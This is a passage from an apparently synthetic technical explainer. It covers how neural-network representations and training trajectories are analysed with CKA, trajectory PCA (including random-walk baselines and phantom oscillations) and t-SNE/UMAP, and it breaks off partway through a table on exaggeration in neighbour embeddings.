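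You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the contrast between local and global. They point out that nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring the sizes of distances. To separate these two differences, they connect all inputs in each representation by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins every point, and count the links that the two trees share. This measure is global but ignores the sizes of distances, and after calibration it too rises with model ability. When they also require the distances to match, agreement weakens at both the local and global scales. Given these results, a flat calibrated CKA does not prove that all global structure differs.

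The number of layers, units and inputs stays the same during a single training run, so these inflations can't by themselves make a given layer's curve rise. They can still distort comparisons between layers. In the image networks of Morcos and colleagues, layers ranged from 64 to 512 channels, and the chance level depends on the width. A shuffled baseline is also very easy to exceed when comparing checkpoints of one network, because their representations of the same photograph are bound to be related.

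Even networks that differ only in their random seed can score below 1 on these measures, so perfect similarity may be too much to expect. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of methods for making a network forget a class, Yong, Ong and Chan retrained an image classifier from scratch several times without that class. Between the retrained networks, CKA in the layer before the output averaged about 0.93 on the remaining classes and 0.80 on the omitted one, so the practical ceiling depends on the inputs.

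The final checkpoint is a questionable reference as well. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, avoid relying on it by computing CKA for each layer between every two epochs (passes through the training data) in a grid of epochs. They trained networks for 4,000 epochs, far beyond the point where the networks labelled every training image correctly. In a residual network trained with Adam, a widely used algorithm that adapts the size of each weight's updates, the first layer's representation late in training was more similar to its random starting one than to the one at the epochs with the best test performance. A comparison with the final state alone would miss this. So the first layer had not settled for good when the network was performing well. The effect did not appear under plain stochastic gradient descent.

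### Does "bottom up" hold in transformers?

In transformers, the evidence supports a bottom-up order for the lowest layers of small language models, but not a general rule that each layer settles only after the one below it.

The clearest support comes from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes each layer's activations with a dictionary and compares the dictionaries of different checkpoints. In models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, only the first two layers reached a similarity of 1 with their final state during the last third of training. Shortly before the end, similarity decreased with depth. The paper also cites a 2024 replication of the bottom-up result on Pythia with CKA, so two rather different indices agree on the order.

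The timing differs from the freeze training schedule, which would freeze layer 1 of a twelve-layer model after a twelfth of training, long before its dictionary had stopped changing. Lower layers can settle first even if all layers keep changing for most of the run.

Vision transformers show a different pattern. Sharon and Dar compared a residual network, ResNet-18, with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The transformer's layers moved from one phase of training to the next together, and more abruptly than the residual network's layers, which were not synchronised. Sharon and Dar attribute the synchrony to the strong influence of the transformer's shortcut connections. Residual networks have shortcuts too, so the explanation must lie in how much of the signal the shortcuts carry. Synchronised phases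 mean that settling does not spread slowly up the network, though lower layers could still be somewhat closer to their final state at a given moment.

Two papers also report trends shared across layers. In *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026), mean SVCCA drops sharply early in training and then levels off in every layer of a transformer. This curve can't be measuring similarity to the final checkpoint, which has to rise to 1 by the end of training, so it isn't directly comparable with Raghu and colleagues' timetable. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) tracks how well extracted concepts account for a model's activations and behaviour, rather than using a similarity index like SVCCA. In Pythia models, it finds a trend across checkpoints at every sampled layer. A trend in every layer is compatible with a bottom-up order, because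 layers can all change in the same direction and still finish at different times.

Heat maps that compare layers with one another show something a timetable of when each layer settles does not, which is that some layers start out similar and become different during training. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), CKA between the layers of a language model is high for many pairs early in training. Later it falls for distant pairs, and the layers form distinct blocks. The diagonal of the heat map doesn't show this change because it compares each layer only with itself.

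Fine-tuning, in which a trained model continues learning on a narrower task, is a separate case. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier CKA work in which fine-tuning BERT changed mainly the top layers and left the lower ones stable. Because BERT was already trained, this result is compatible with its lower layers having settled either together or one by one during pretraining. The same paper points to layer freezing as a way to establish which layers cause an effect. For transformers trained from scratch, freezing layers at different times and in different orders would more directly test the claim that layers settle from the bottom up than another similarity index would.

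## When does PCA of a training run show real stages, and when only gradual drift?

Trajectory PCA plots the path of a whole network, with one dot per checkpoint, whereas similarity indices follow one layer at a time. It is risky to interpret bends in the path as boundaries between stages of learning, as researchers often do, because a path of purely random steps, which has no stages, also bends under PCA, and always in the same way. A bend can still mark a real change in the network, but showing this requires evidence from outside the plot.

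### Weights, outputs and losses as coordinates

Each checkpoint is one row of the matrix, and the columns can hold weights, outputs on a fixed set of inputs, or losses on a fixed set of examples. Using outputs avoids the problem that many settings of the weights compute the same function. Losses are coarser than outputs because they show how wrong each answer is but not which wrong answer the network gave.

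In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) used the weights. They first explained why plotting the path along two random directions doesn't work. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi D)}$ in size, or 0.00025 for ten million weights. A random direction is therefore almost perpendicular to the movement of the weights, and the plot misses nearly all of it. Earlier researchers had plotted one direction from the start of training to the end and one random direction, which made every path look straight because the random axis captured almost none of the movement.

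Li and colleagues instead computed the two leading principal components of the weights saved after each epoch of training VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They drew the training paths in these two components over contour maps of the loss. Early in training, the paths tended to cross the contours at right angles, which means they went straight downhill. In runs with small batches (few examples per update) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the paths later turned almost parallel to the contours and circled the solution. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, the path bent sharply and dropped into a nearby minimum.

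We can trust those kinks because the researchers changed the learning rate themselves and knew when they did. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the paths are very low-dimensional is weaker. They based it on two components capturing between 40% and 90% of the variation in the paths. To judge that inference, we need to know how much variation two components capture when a path is not low-dimensional.

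### Three edges of a cube

Take a path with four checkpoints that runs along three edges of a cube:

$$(0,0,0)\to(1,0,0)\to(1,1,0)\to(1,1,1).$$

All three steps have length 1, and each is at right angles to the other two. Nothing distinguishes the middle of this path as a turning point between two phases. PCA places the four checkpoints at

$$(0.85,\,0.35),\quad(0.35,\,-0.35),\quad(-0.35,\,-0.35),\quad(-0.85,\,0.35).$$

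The first coordinate falls steadily while the second falls and then rises, so the plot is U-shaped. Together, the two coordinates capture 88% of the variance. Someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the network moved in one direction for the first half of training and then reversed part of the change.

The U shape arises because the first component separates early checkpoints from late ones, which are the farthest apart. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, so it captures the largest remaining difference, which is between the middle of the path and its two ends.

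### PCA of a random walk

A long random walk in many dimensions behaves like the path on the cube. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the result of applying PCA to such a walk, correcting and extending Moore and Ahmed's 2017 analysis of influenza evolution. The derivation relies on an approximation for large matrices. Working with the differences between successive checkpoints gives the same result with simpler mathematics.

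Let each position $x_t$ be the previous position plus an independent random step with mean zero, for $n$ positions in $d$ dimensions. If $d$ is much larger than $n$ and the steps vary in many directions, the steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another, just as a random direction is almost at right angles to the training path. We choose units in which each step has length 1, put the positions in the rows of $X$, and subtract the column means.

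PCA writes $X=USV^\top$, and the position of checkpoint $t$ on component $k$ is $s_kU_{tk}$. Since

$$G=XX^\top=US^2U^\top,$$

the $n\times n$ table $G$ of dot products between checkpoints contains everything needed for the plot. Its eigenvectors give the shape of each component over time, and its eigenvalues $s_k^2$ give the variances.

Let $R$ be the matrix whose rows are the steps, and $D$ the matrix that takes the difference between each row and the next. Then $DX=R$, and $RR^\top=I$ because the steps are perpendicular and have length 1. For any list $u$ of $n$ numbers with mean zero,

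$$D\,(G D^\top D u)=(DX)(DX)^\top Du=RR^\top Du=Du .$$

So $GD^\top Du$ and $u$ have the same differences between neighbours. Both also have mean zero, so they are equal. $G$ therefore inverts $D^\top D$ on mean-zero vectors, where the two matrices have the same eigenvectors and reciprocal eigenvalues.

The matrix $D^\top D$ replaces each $u_t$ by $2u_t-u_{t-1}-u_{t+1}$, except at the two ends, where there is only one neighbour to subtract. Try a cosine, $u_t=\cos\!\left(\pi k(t-\tfrac12)/n\right)$. The identity $\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b)=2\cos a\cos b$ gives

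$$2u_t-u_{t-1}-u_{t+1}=2\left[1-\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}\right]u_t ,$$

and the $\tfrac12$ makes the equation hold at the ends too. The components of the walk are therefore cosines, with variances

$$s_k^2=\frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}\qquad\text{for small }k .$$

Because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, component $k$ holds a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the total variance. The first component holds 60.8%, the second 15.2% and the third 6.8%. The first two together hold 76%, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to about 80%, and the first twelve hold 95%.

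As $\theta$ runs from 0 to $\pi$ over the walk, the first component follows $\cos\theta$ and the second follows $\cos2\theta$ at half the size. Since $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola that turns exactly at the middle checkpoint. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Curves that combine two such oscillations are called Lissajous curves. The plotted path moves slowly near both ends and faster in between, although all the real steps are equally long. A viewer could easily mistake this for a slow start followed by convergence.

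To test the formulas, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the gap between the simulated and predicted curves was mostly smaller than the thickness of the plotted lines. The curves had the same shapes, with some extra noise, in a walk in only 1,000 dimensions whose steps varied more in some directions than in others.

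The first two principal components of a random walk hold 76% of its variance, even though the walk takes a new direction at every step and so is as high-dimensional as a path with that many points can be. The 40% to 90% that Li and colleagues found for training paths is therefore not evidence that training follows a low-dimensional path. Some of their paths had less of their variance in two components than a random walk does, though the comparison is rough because the size of the weight updates changes during training.

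### ResNet-50 next to a random walk

To compare this with real training, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50-v2, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet photographs for 150,000 steps. The network has about 25 million weights, so they first compressed each checkpoint to 30,000 numbers with a random projection. They recorded every step for 1,500 steps at the start, middle and end of training, and every hundredth step throughout.

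The plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component held more variance than the formula predicts, particularly at the end of training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein interpret this as a random walk with drift, in which the network also moves in a consistent direction over long spans. They point out that a constant drift changes the PCA of a long walk very little. The first component aligns with the drift, and the others behave as they would without it.

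The network reached 71.5% accuracy on images it had not trained on, so these plots show that successful training can produce nearly the same curve as a random walk. The resemblance weakened late in training, and over the whole run the paths looked more like a random walk whose steps shrink exponentially.

A much simpler model behaved differently. In a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the variance was spread more evenly over the components after the first. This fits an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards a centre:

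$$x_t=(1-\alpha)x_{t-1}+\xi_t ,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the random step and $\alpha$ the strength of the pull. In many dimensions, such a walk never gets back to the centre. It moves outwards like an ordinary random walk until its distance from the centre reaches about $1/\sqrt{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$ step lengths, and then wanders over a sphere of that radius. With $\alpha=0.01$, the radius is about 7 step lengths and the walk gets there after roughly 50 steps. If the recording is much longer than that, the parabola breaks up. A plot without a parabola can therefore mean that the network has stopped making progress and is jittering around a minimum, which isn't a sequence of stages either.

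A random walk can look purposeful when plotted with PCA, and the forum post *the purposeful drunkard* describes how this misled its author and a collaborator. While following up earlier work on modular addition, they ran a sampler, which moves the weights at random near those of a trained network. The first two principal components traced a purposeful-looking curve, so they concluded that the sampler must be drifting in some hidden direction, even though all their other measurements indicated that it was unbiased. The author later plotted random walks in the same way and found similar curves, which grew smoother as the number of dimensions rose from 5 to 500.

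### Phantom oscillations

PCA can produce such waves even when the steps are not random. Shinn (2023) introduced the term "phantom oscillations" for wave-shaped principal components of data that contain no oscillation. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that if measurements change gradually over time or space, the directions of greatest variance come out as slow waves, whatever caused the change. Almost any training run meets this condition, because each update changes the network's weights only slightly.

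Shinn's other cause is small differences in timing. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) contains the algebra. Suppose that all neurons follow the same curve $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t)=a_iz(t+\tau_i)\approx a_iz(t)+a_i\tau_iz'(t).$$

There is only one signal, but PCA finds a second component that looks like the signal's rate of change.

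A parabola can also appear in PCA of losses, with test examples in place of neurons. If the loss $z$ on each example falls once from high to low along the same curve, but slightly earlier for some examples than for others, the first component follows the average loss and the second follows how fast it is falling. For the logistic curve, a standard S-shaped fall from 1 to 0, the rate of fall is proportional to $z(1-z)$, so plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola that turns when the average loss has fallen halfway. Here the turn does coincide with a real event, but it adds no information about timing beyond the average loss curve.

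### The turn in modular addition

The tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) applies PCA to losses in a well-known case, where a one-layer transformer learns to compute $(x+y) \bmod 113$, the remainder after dividing $x+y$ by 113. The model trains on 80% of the possible sums, and the rest are held out for validation. At first it memorises the training sums and gets the others wrong. After many epochs it suddenly solves the held-out sums too, which is called grokking.

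The tutorial records the model's losses on a fixed subset of the held-out sums at each checkpoint of a 500-epoch training run. In the PCA plot of these losses, the path changes direction just when the validation loss drops sharply to zero.

They argue that PCA can reveal which examples a model learns together, even if nobody has sorted the examples beforehand. If a model learns half of a dataset and then the other half, the loss vector moves in one direction and then at right angles to it, tracing an L-shaped path. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced along this path, we can compute how PCA divides the variance among the principal components.

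| Path | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two equal straight stages at right angles | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| High-dimensional random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% | 17% |

In both the two-stage path and the random walk, the first component has four times the variance of the second, and the path turns in the middle. The turn is sharp for real stages and round for the walk. The later components also differ, but a plot of PC2 against PC1 doesn't show them. Noise in a real run blurs both differences, so a bend in a noisy plot is weak evidence of stages by itself.

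In modular addition, other research has established that the model switches from memorising to generalising, so the turn marks a real change. But its agreement with the validation loss can't confirm the method, because the plotted columns are themselves validation losses and the average validation loss is a weighted sum of such losses. The tutorial reports no random-walk baseline.

A second analysis in the ICLR Blogposts tutorial is more independent. It summarised the weights at each checkpoint by statistics such as their norms, means and variances, then fitted a hidden Markov model to those statistics. This kind of model assumes that an unseen state generates the measurements and occasionally switches, and it uses the switches to divide the sequence into stretches. The model found three phases, which roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence, although the losses were not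 among its inputs.

### Testing whether the network uses a pattern

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) had to rule out phantom patterns in networks they trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each network learns an embedding, a list of values, to represent each possible number of protons or neutrons. Under PCA, the embeddings of successive numbers form a helix. Neighbouring nuclei have similar properties, so the embeddings could form a smooth sequence, the kind of data that produces phantom oscillations.

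In one of two checks, the researchers set all but the first $k$ components of the embeddings or activations to zero, converted the result back to the original coordinates and ran the rest of the network on it. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy, so those components contain information that the network uses.

The other check compares the components with phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and slower waves hold more variance. Kitouni and colleagues found a leading component that doesn't fit this description. It separates even proton numbers from odd ones, so it alternates with each added proton, which is the highest possible frequency. If smoothness alone produced the components, this one would hold the least variance. It also has a physical explanation, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

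These checks concern the components of embeddings and activations, where each dot represents an input number or nucleus rather than a checkpoint. One could apply the first check to a weight trajectory by rebuilding a checkpoint from the leading components and measuring the rebuilt network's loss. A low loss would show that the components preserve what the network needs to perform well, but not that a bend in the path separates two stages.

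### Transformers that turn towards ridge regression and away again

The most convincing example of trajectory PCA revealing a stage is a study of small transformers by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each input is a sequence of 16 pairs $(x_j,y_j)$, where $x_j$ is a list of eight random numbers and

$$y_j=t\cdot x_j+\text{noise}.$$

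The hidden list $t$, called the task, is the same throughout a sequence. The transformer has to predict each $y$ from the pairs before it. The training tasks come from a fixed set of $M$ tasks, and the researchers varied $M$ from 1 to 32,768. In one further run, every sequence had a new task.

There are two good ways to solve this problem. Ridge regression estimates the task from the earlier pairs alone. If the matrix $A$ holds their inputs, the vector $y$ their outputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the estimate is

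$$\hat t=(A^\top A+\sigma^2I)^{-1}A^\top y .$$

This works for any task. The alternative is to memorise the $M$ training tasks $t_1,\dots,t_M$ and average them according to how well each fits the earlier pairs:

$$\hat t=\sum_m p_mt_m,\qquad p_m\propto\exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr).$$

Memorising gives lower error on the training tasks and higher error on new ones.

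To compare the runs, the researchers used joint trajectory PCA, which puts the checkpoints of all runs into one matrix so that every path has the same axes. There were 24 runs with 2,203 checkpoints each. For each checkpoint, they recorded the model's predictions on 512 sequences, all from one task that was in every training set, which gave 8,192 numbers. They added the predictions of ridge regression and of the memorising solutions after fitting the PCA, so these points did not affect the axes.

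With few training tasks, the paths go straight to the memorising solution. As the number of tasks $M$ grows, the paths bend further towards ridge regression before turning to the memorising solution. Carroll and colleagues call this temporary bend "transient ridge". With 362 or more tasks, the paths go to ridge regression and stay there.

The two components hold 27.5% of the variance. For 24 independent random walks from the same starting point, a calculation like the one above gives 7%, so the transformers share much more of their movement than independent walks would. Some of this is expected, since they all started from the same weights and learned related tasks. The 76% for a single random walk is the wrong comparison, because separate walks soon move in different directions and no single plane can capture them all.

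Carroll and colleagues cite the random-walk result and warn that a turning point in such a plot may have no meaningful cause. They trust this one only because a separate measurement agrees with it. They tested every checkpoint on sequences from tasks outside the training set. For $M$ between 16 and 128, the loss on these sequences fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorising solution. The loss was lowest when the second component turned, at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128, out of 150,000 steps.

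The loss on tasks absent from the training data is a good check because the PCA used none of those sequences. An artefact of PCA could bend the path, but it could not make the loss on those tasks fall and then rise.

Other results in the paper support the same interpretation. The researchers measured the distance from the models' predictions to both solutions using all 8,192 numbers. This avoids relying on the plot, which hides 72.5% of the variance and can make distant points look close. They also found that the predictions at the third to fifth pairs contribute most to the second component. The two solutions differ strongly there because knowing the possible tasks in advance helps a lot when there are so few pairs to go on.

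The first component is less informative because it closely follows the loss on the shared task and mostly reflects how far training has progressed. We would expect this of almost any gradual process.

### Why the detour happens

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They borrow it from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution after $n$ observations is approximately the one with the lowest value of

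$$n\ell+\lambda\log n .$$

Here $\ell$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that acts as an effective number of parameters. The first term grows faster with $n$ than the second, so a simple but less accurate solution can be preferred until $n$ becomes large enough. If the memorising solution has a loss 0.001 lower and a complexity 10 higher than ridge regression, ridge regression is preferred until $n$ reaches about 117,000. If the difference in loss is only 0.0001, the switch comes at about 1.4 million. More training tasks make the difference in loss smaller, which would explain why the turn comes later as $M$ grows.

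The researchers' estimates partly agree with this account. The complexity of the fully trained memorising models rises with $M$ and passes that of ridge regression at about the value of $M$ where the detour begins to appear, but above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stops rising. The theory also predicts that every model will eventually leave ridge regression, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Limited capacity or too little training might explain this, but the researchers leave the question open. The evidence for the detour doesn't depend on the theory, because it comes from the models' predictions and their loss on new tasks.

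### Shared paths and one-number summaries

A plot of a single run is weak evidence for low dimensionality, but agreement among many runs is stronger. *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold* (Mao et al., 2024) studies networks' predictions rather than their weights. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) summarizes it as showing that training paths concentrate on low-dimensional surfaces across different architectures and training choices. Independent random walks would not do this, as the 7% figure illustrates. But networks that start by guessing and end up mostly correct have similar start and end points in the space of predictions, so their paths would share some directions even if they learned in different ways. It would be more interesting if they also took similar routes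 between those points.

Jiménez-González and colleagues compress the weight trajectory much further, to a single number per epoch. They trained a network with one hidden layer and about 50,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, then computed the distance between the weights at each pair of epochs. To these distances they applied classical multidimensional scaling, which looks for positions that reproduce them. With straight-line distances, this gives the same coordinates as PCA, so the single number is in effect the first component of trajectory PCA.

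They tested whether this number preserves the network's sensitivity to its starting point. They changed the starting weights by at most $10^{-8}$ and measured how quickly the original and changed runs separated. At high learning rates, the distance between the runs grew exponentially. The growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, was very similar whether they calculated it from all the weights or from the single number. Their two estimates of when runs stop behaving alike, one from the single number and one from the test accuracy, had a correlation of 0.69.

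This is useful for studying instability, but it doesn't justify interpreting bends in the curve as stages. If the difference between two runs grows as $e^{\lambda t}$ along some direction, then the difference in almost any weighted sum of the weights grows at the same rate, except when the sum's coefficient vector is exactly perpendicular to that direction. A projection can therefore preserve the exponent without preserving the rest of the path. At low learning rates, the single number changed smoothly in one direction throughout training, as the first principal component of a random walk also does.

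### What to check before believing a turn

The most basic check is a random-walk baseline. A comment on *The purposeful drunkard* suggests comparing the variances of the components with those from shuffled data. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints doesn't change these variances, because PCA ignores row order. Shuffling each column separately destroys all continuity over time, so even a random walk looks highly structured by comparison.

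A better baseline comes from adding up the differences between successive checkpoints in random order and repeating the PCA on the resulting path, which has the same start, end and step sizes. If the original path was a random walk, the second component keeps about 15% of the variance. If it had two straight stages, the shuffled path mixes steps from both and is nearly straight, so the second component's share drops from 20% to almost nothing. The test takes little compute even for large networks, because it needs only the dot products between steps.

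Momentum carries part of each update into the next, which complicates the test by making neighbouring steps similar. In the ResNet-50 run, an update's influence took about 69 steps to fall to a third, so checkpoints for the test should be several hundred steps apart. The test also can't distinguish an abrupt switch from a slow change of direction, because both depend on the order of the steps.

Checkpoint spacing also needs checking, because PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight, so saving more of them early in training makes early changes count for more. Carroll and colleagues obtained similar plots from logarithmically spaced checkpoints and from their mixture of logarithmic and even spacing, but fairly different ones from even spacing alone. A turn that appears under only one spacing may result more from the timing of the checkpoints than from a change in the network.

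Repeating a run with different random seeds helps separate repeatable changes from accidents of one run. A joint PCA of these runs should use outputs or losses, because weights from different starting points are not directly comparable. Carroll and colleagues' runs with few tasks were a useful control, because they had the same axes and checkpoint times as the other runs but made no detour. However, the main experiments used only one seed, so they don't show how much the turning points would vary across seeds.

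Finally, an independent measure, such as performance on inputs left out of the PCA, should change at the turning point. This measure is best chosen before looking at the plot, because someone who tries dozens of measures afterwards will probably find one that changes near any given bend. A turn without such support could still be meaningful. In another comment on the forum post, a reader conjectures that when development occurs in stages, the first component tends to track how far development has progressed, so the turn in the second component falls at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the midpoint of training. The reader reports seeing this in a few systems but had not finished a proof.

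## How do t-SNE and UMAP arrange points, and what do they distort?

For PCA, we can calculate what a plot leaves out and, in cases like the random walk, what shapes it makes from noise. Both are harder to calculate for t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which move dots around the page until neighbours in the data are close together.

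t-SNE and UMAP plots are fairly good at showing which inputs belong near each other, but poor at showing how spread out a group is or how far it lies from another group. They can also show sharp clusters when the data have hardly any. Much of this follows from how the two methods convert distances into neighbour weights, which we can work out for a single point with three neighbours.

### Neighbour probabilities and perplexity

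Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, convert the distances around each point $i$ into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)} .$$

This is the chance of picking point $j$ if we pick one neighbour of $i$ at random and favour close points according to a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$. Suppose point $i$ has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and $\sigma_i=1$. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

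The user doesn't choose $\sigma_i$ directly. Instead, the user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point this perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

If $k$ neighbours are equally likely, the perplexity is $k$. In the example, $H_i$ is 0.79 and the perplexity is 1.7, because one neighbour has most of the probability. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values, and most programs default to 30.

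If every distance in this example were ten times larger and $\sigma_i$ stayed at 1, the nearest neighbour would get practically all the probability, and the perplexity would fall to about 1. To restore the perplexity to 1.7, t-SNE raises $\sigma_i$ to 10. The formula contains only the ratio of distance to $\sigma_i$, so the probabilities return to 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. A sparse cluster therefore produces the same probabilities among its own points as a dense one of the same shape. This removes the information about density before t-SNE places any points, so it draws the two clusters alike.

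Point $j$ may be the nearest neighbour of $i$ when $i$ is not the nearest neighbour of $j$, so t-SNE averages the two directions, using $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ points. Each point's probabilities then add up to at least $1/2n$, so even an extreme outlier has some neighbours that attract it.

### Heavy tails on the page

t-SNE computes a second set of probabilities from the positions $y_i$ of the dots on the page:

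$$q_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}} .$$

It then moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

The divergence penalises placing true neighbours far apart much more than placing non-neighbours close together. If a pair of true neighbours has $p_{ij}=0.01$ but sits so far apart that $q_{ij}=0.0001$, it adds 0.046 to the sum. If we swap the two values, so that non-neighbours sit close together, the term is about $-0.0005$. Non-neighbours placed close together increase the divergence only indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and a larger share for them leaves less for true neighbours.

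t-SNE uses a different curve for the page than for the data to avoid what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, which affected an earlier version that used a bell curve for both. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a disc on a page multiplies its area by only 4. The page therefore doesn't have enough room for all the points at moderate distances, and many end up too far away. Each of these exerts a slight pull, and together the pulls draw the points into the centre of the plot.

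The curve $1/(1+d^2)$ falls much more slowly than the bell curve $e^{-d^2}$. Both equal 1 when two dots are on the same spot, but the bell curve falls to 0.01 at a distance of 2.1 and the heavy-tailed curve at 9.9. Moderately dissimilar points can therefore move far apart with little increase in t-SNE's loss. This creates the white gaps between clusters that made t-SNE popular, but also makes the width of a gap a poor guide to distance in the data.

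### UMAP's neighbour graph

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph that links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The user sets $k$ through the parameter `n_neighbors`, which defaults to 15. The link from $i$ to $j$ has the weight

$$v_{j|i}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points, $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and the program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 with $k=3$, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Multiplying all distances by ten multiplies $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_i$ by ten too and changes nothing, so UMAP discards density for the same reason as t-SNE. It merges the two directions of a link into $v_{ij}=v_{j|i}+v_{i|j}-v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$,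 which is large if either direction is strong.

UMAP gives two points at distance $d$ in the plot the similarity $w=1/(1+ad^{2b})$. It fits $a$ and $b$ so that the similarity stays near 1 up to roughly the distance `min_dist` and then falls. A small `min_dist` lets neighbours form tight clumps, and a larger one spreads them out, even though the graph is the same. The tightness of a clump therefore depends partly on this setting.

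UMAP's loss is a cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

$$-\sum_{i,j}\left[v_{ij}\log w_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\right].$$

Reducing the first term pulls linked dots together, and reducing the second pushes unlinked dots apart. Nearly all pairs are unlinked, so computing every push would take too long. For each pull, the program applies pushes from only five randomly chosen dots, a shortcut called negative sampling.

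### Attraction against repulsion

The two programs look unrelated on paper, but their plots differ mainly in how strongly neighbours attract. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, showed this by writing both as forces on the dots. With $w_{ij}=1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$ and $v_{ij}=n\,p_{ij}$, the force on dot $i$ in t-SNE is proportional to

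$$\sum_j v_{ij}w_{ij}(y_j-y_i)\;-\;r\sum_j w_{ij}^2(y_j-y_i),$$

where $r$, the strength of the repulsion, equals $n$ divided by the sum of all the $w_{ij}$. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, $r$ was about 0.01 when the program finished. UMAP's forces have almost the same form, but its loss function implies $r=1$. This ought to push the dots much farther apart than in t-SNE, yet UMAP's clusters are tighter.

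Böhm and colleagues traced the contradiction to negative sampling, which skips most of the pushes between points. When they wrote a version of UMAP that computes every push, they had to cut the repulsion to 0.0001 of its stated strength to reproduce the usual UMAP plot of MNIST. They also found that the effective repulsion falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, so UMAP plots of 5,000 and 50,000 inputs balance attraction and repulsion differently even with identical settings. They conclude that UMAP's compact look is an unintended effect of negative sampling and owes little to the method's cross-entropy loss or topological theory.

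They then ran t-SNE with the attraction multiplied by a constant factor, called exaggeration. At a factor of about 4, the plots closely resembled UMAP's, and at about 30 they resembled those of ForceAtlas2, a program for drawing networks. The results for MNIST show what the extra attraction costs:

| Exaggeration | Similar to | Appearance of the ten digits | Share of 15 nearest neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
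| 1 | default t-SNE | ten clusters, narrow gaps | 0.34 |
| 4 | UMAP | compact clusters, wide gaps, 4/7/9 and 3/5/8 grouped | 0.12 |
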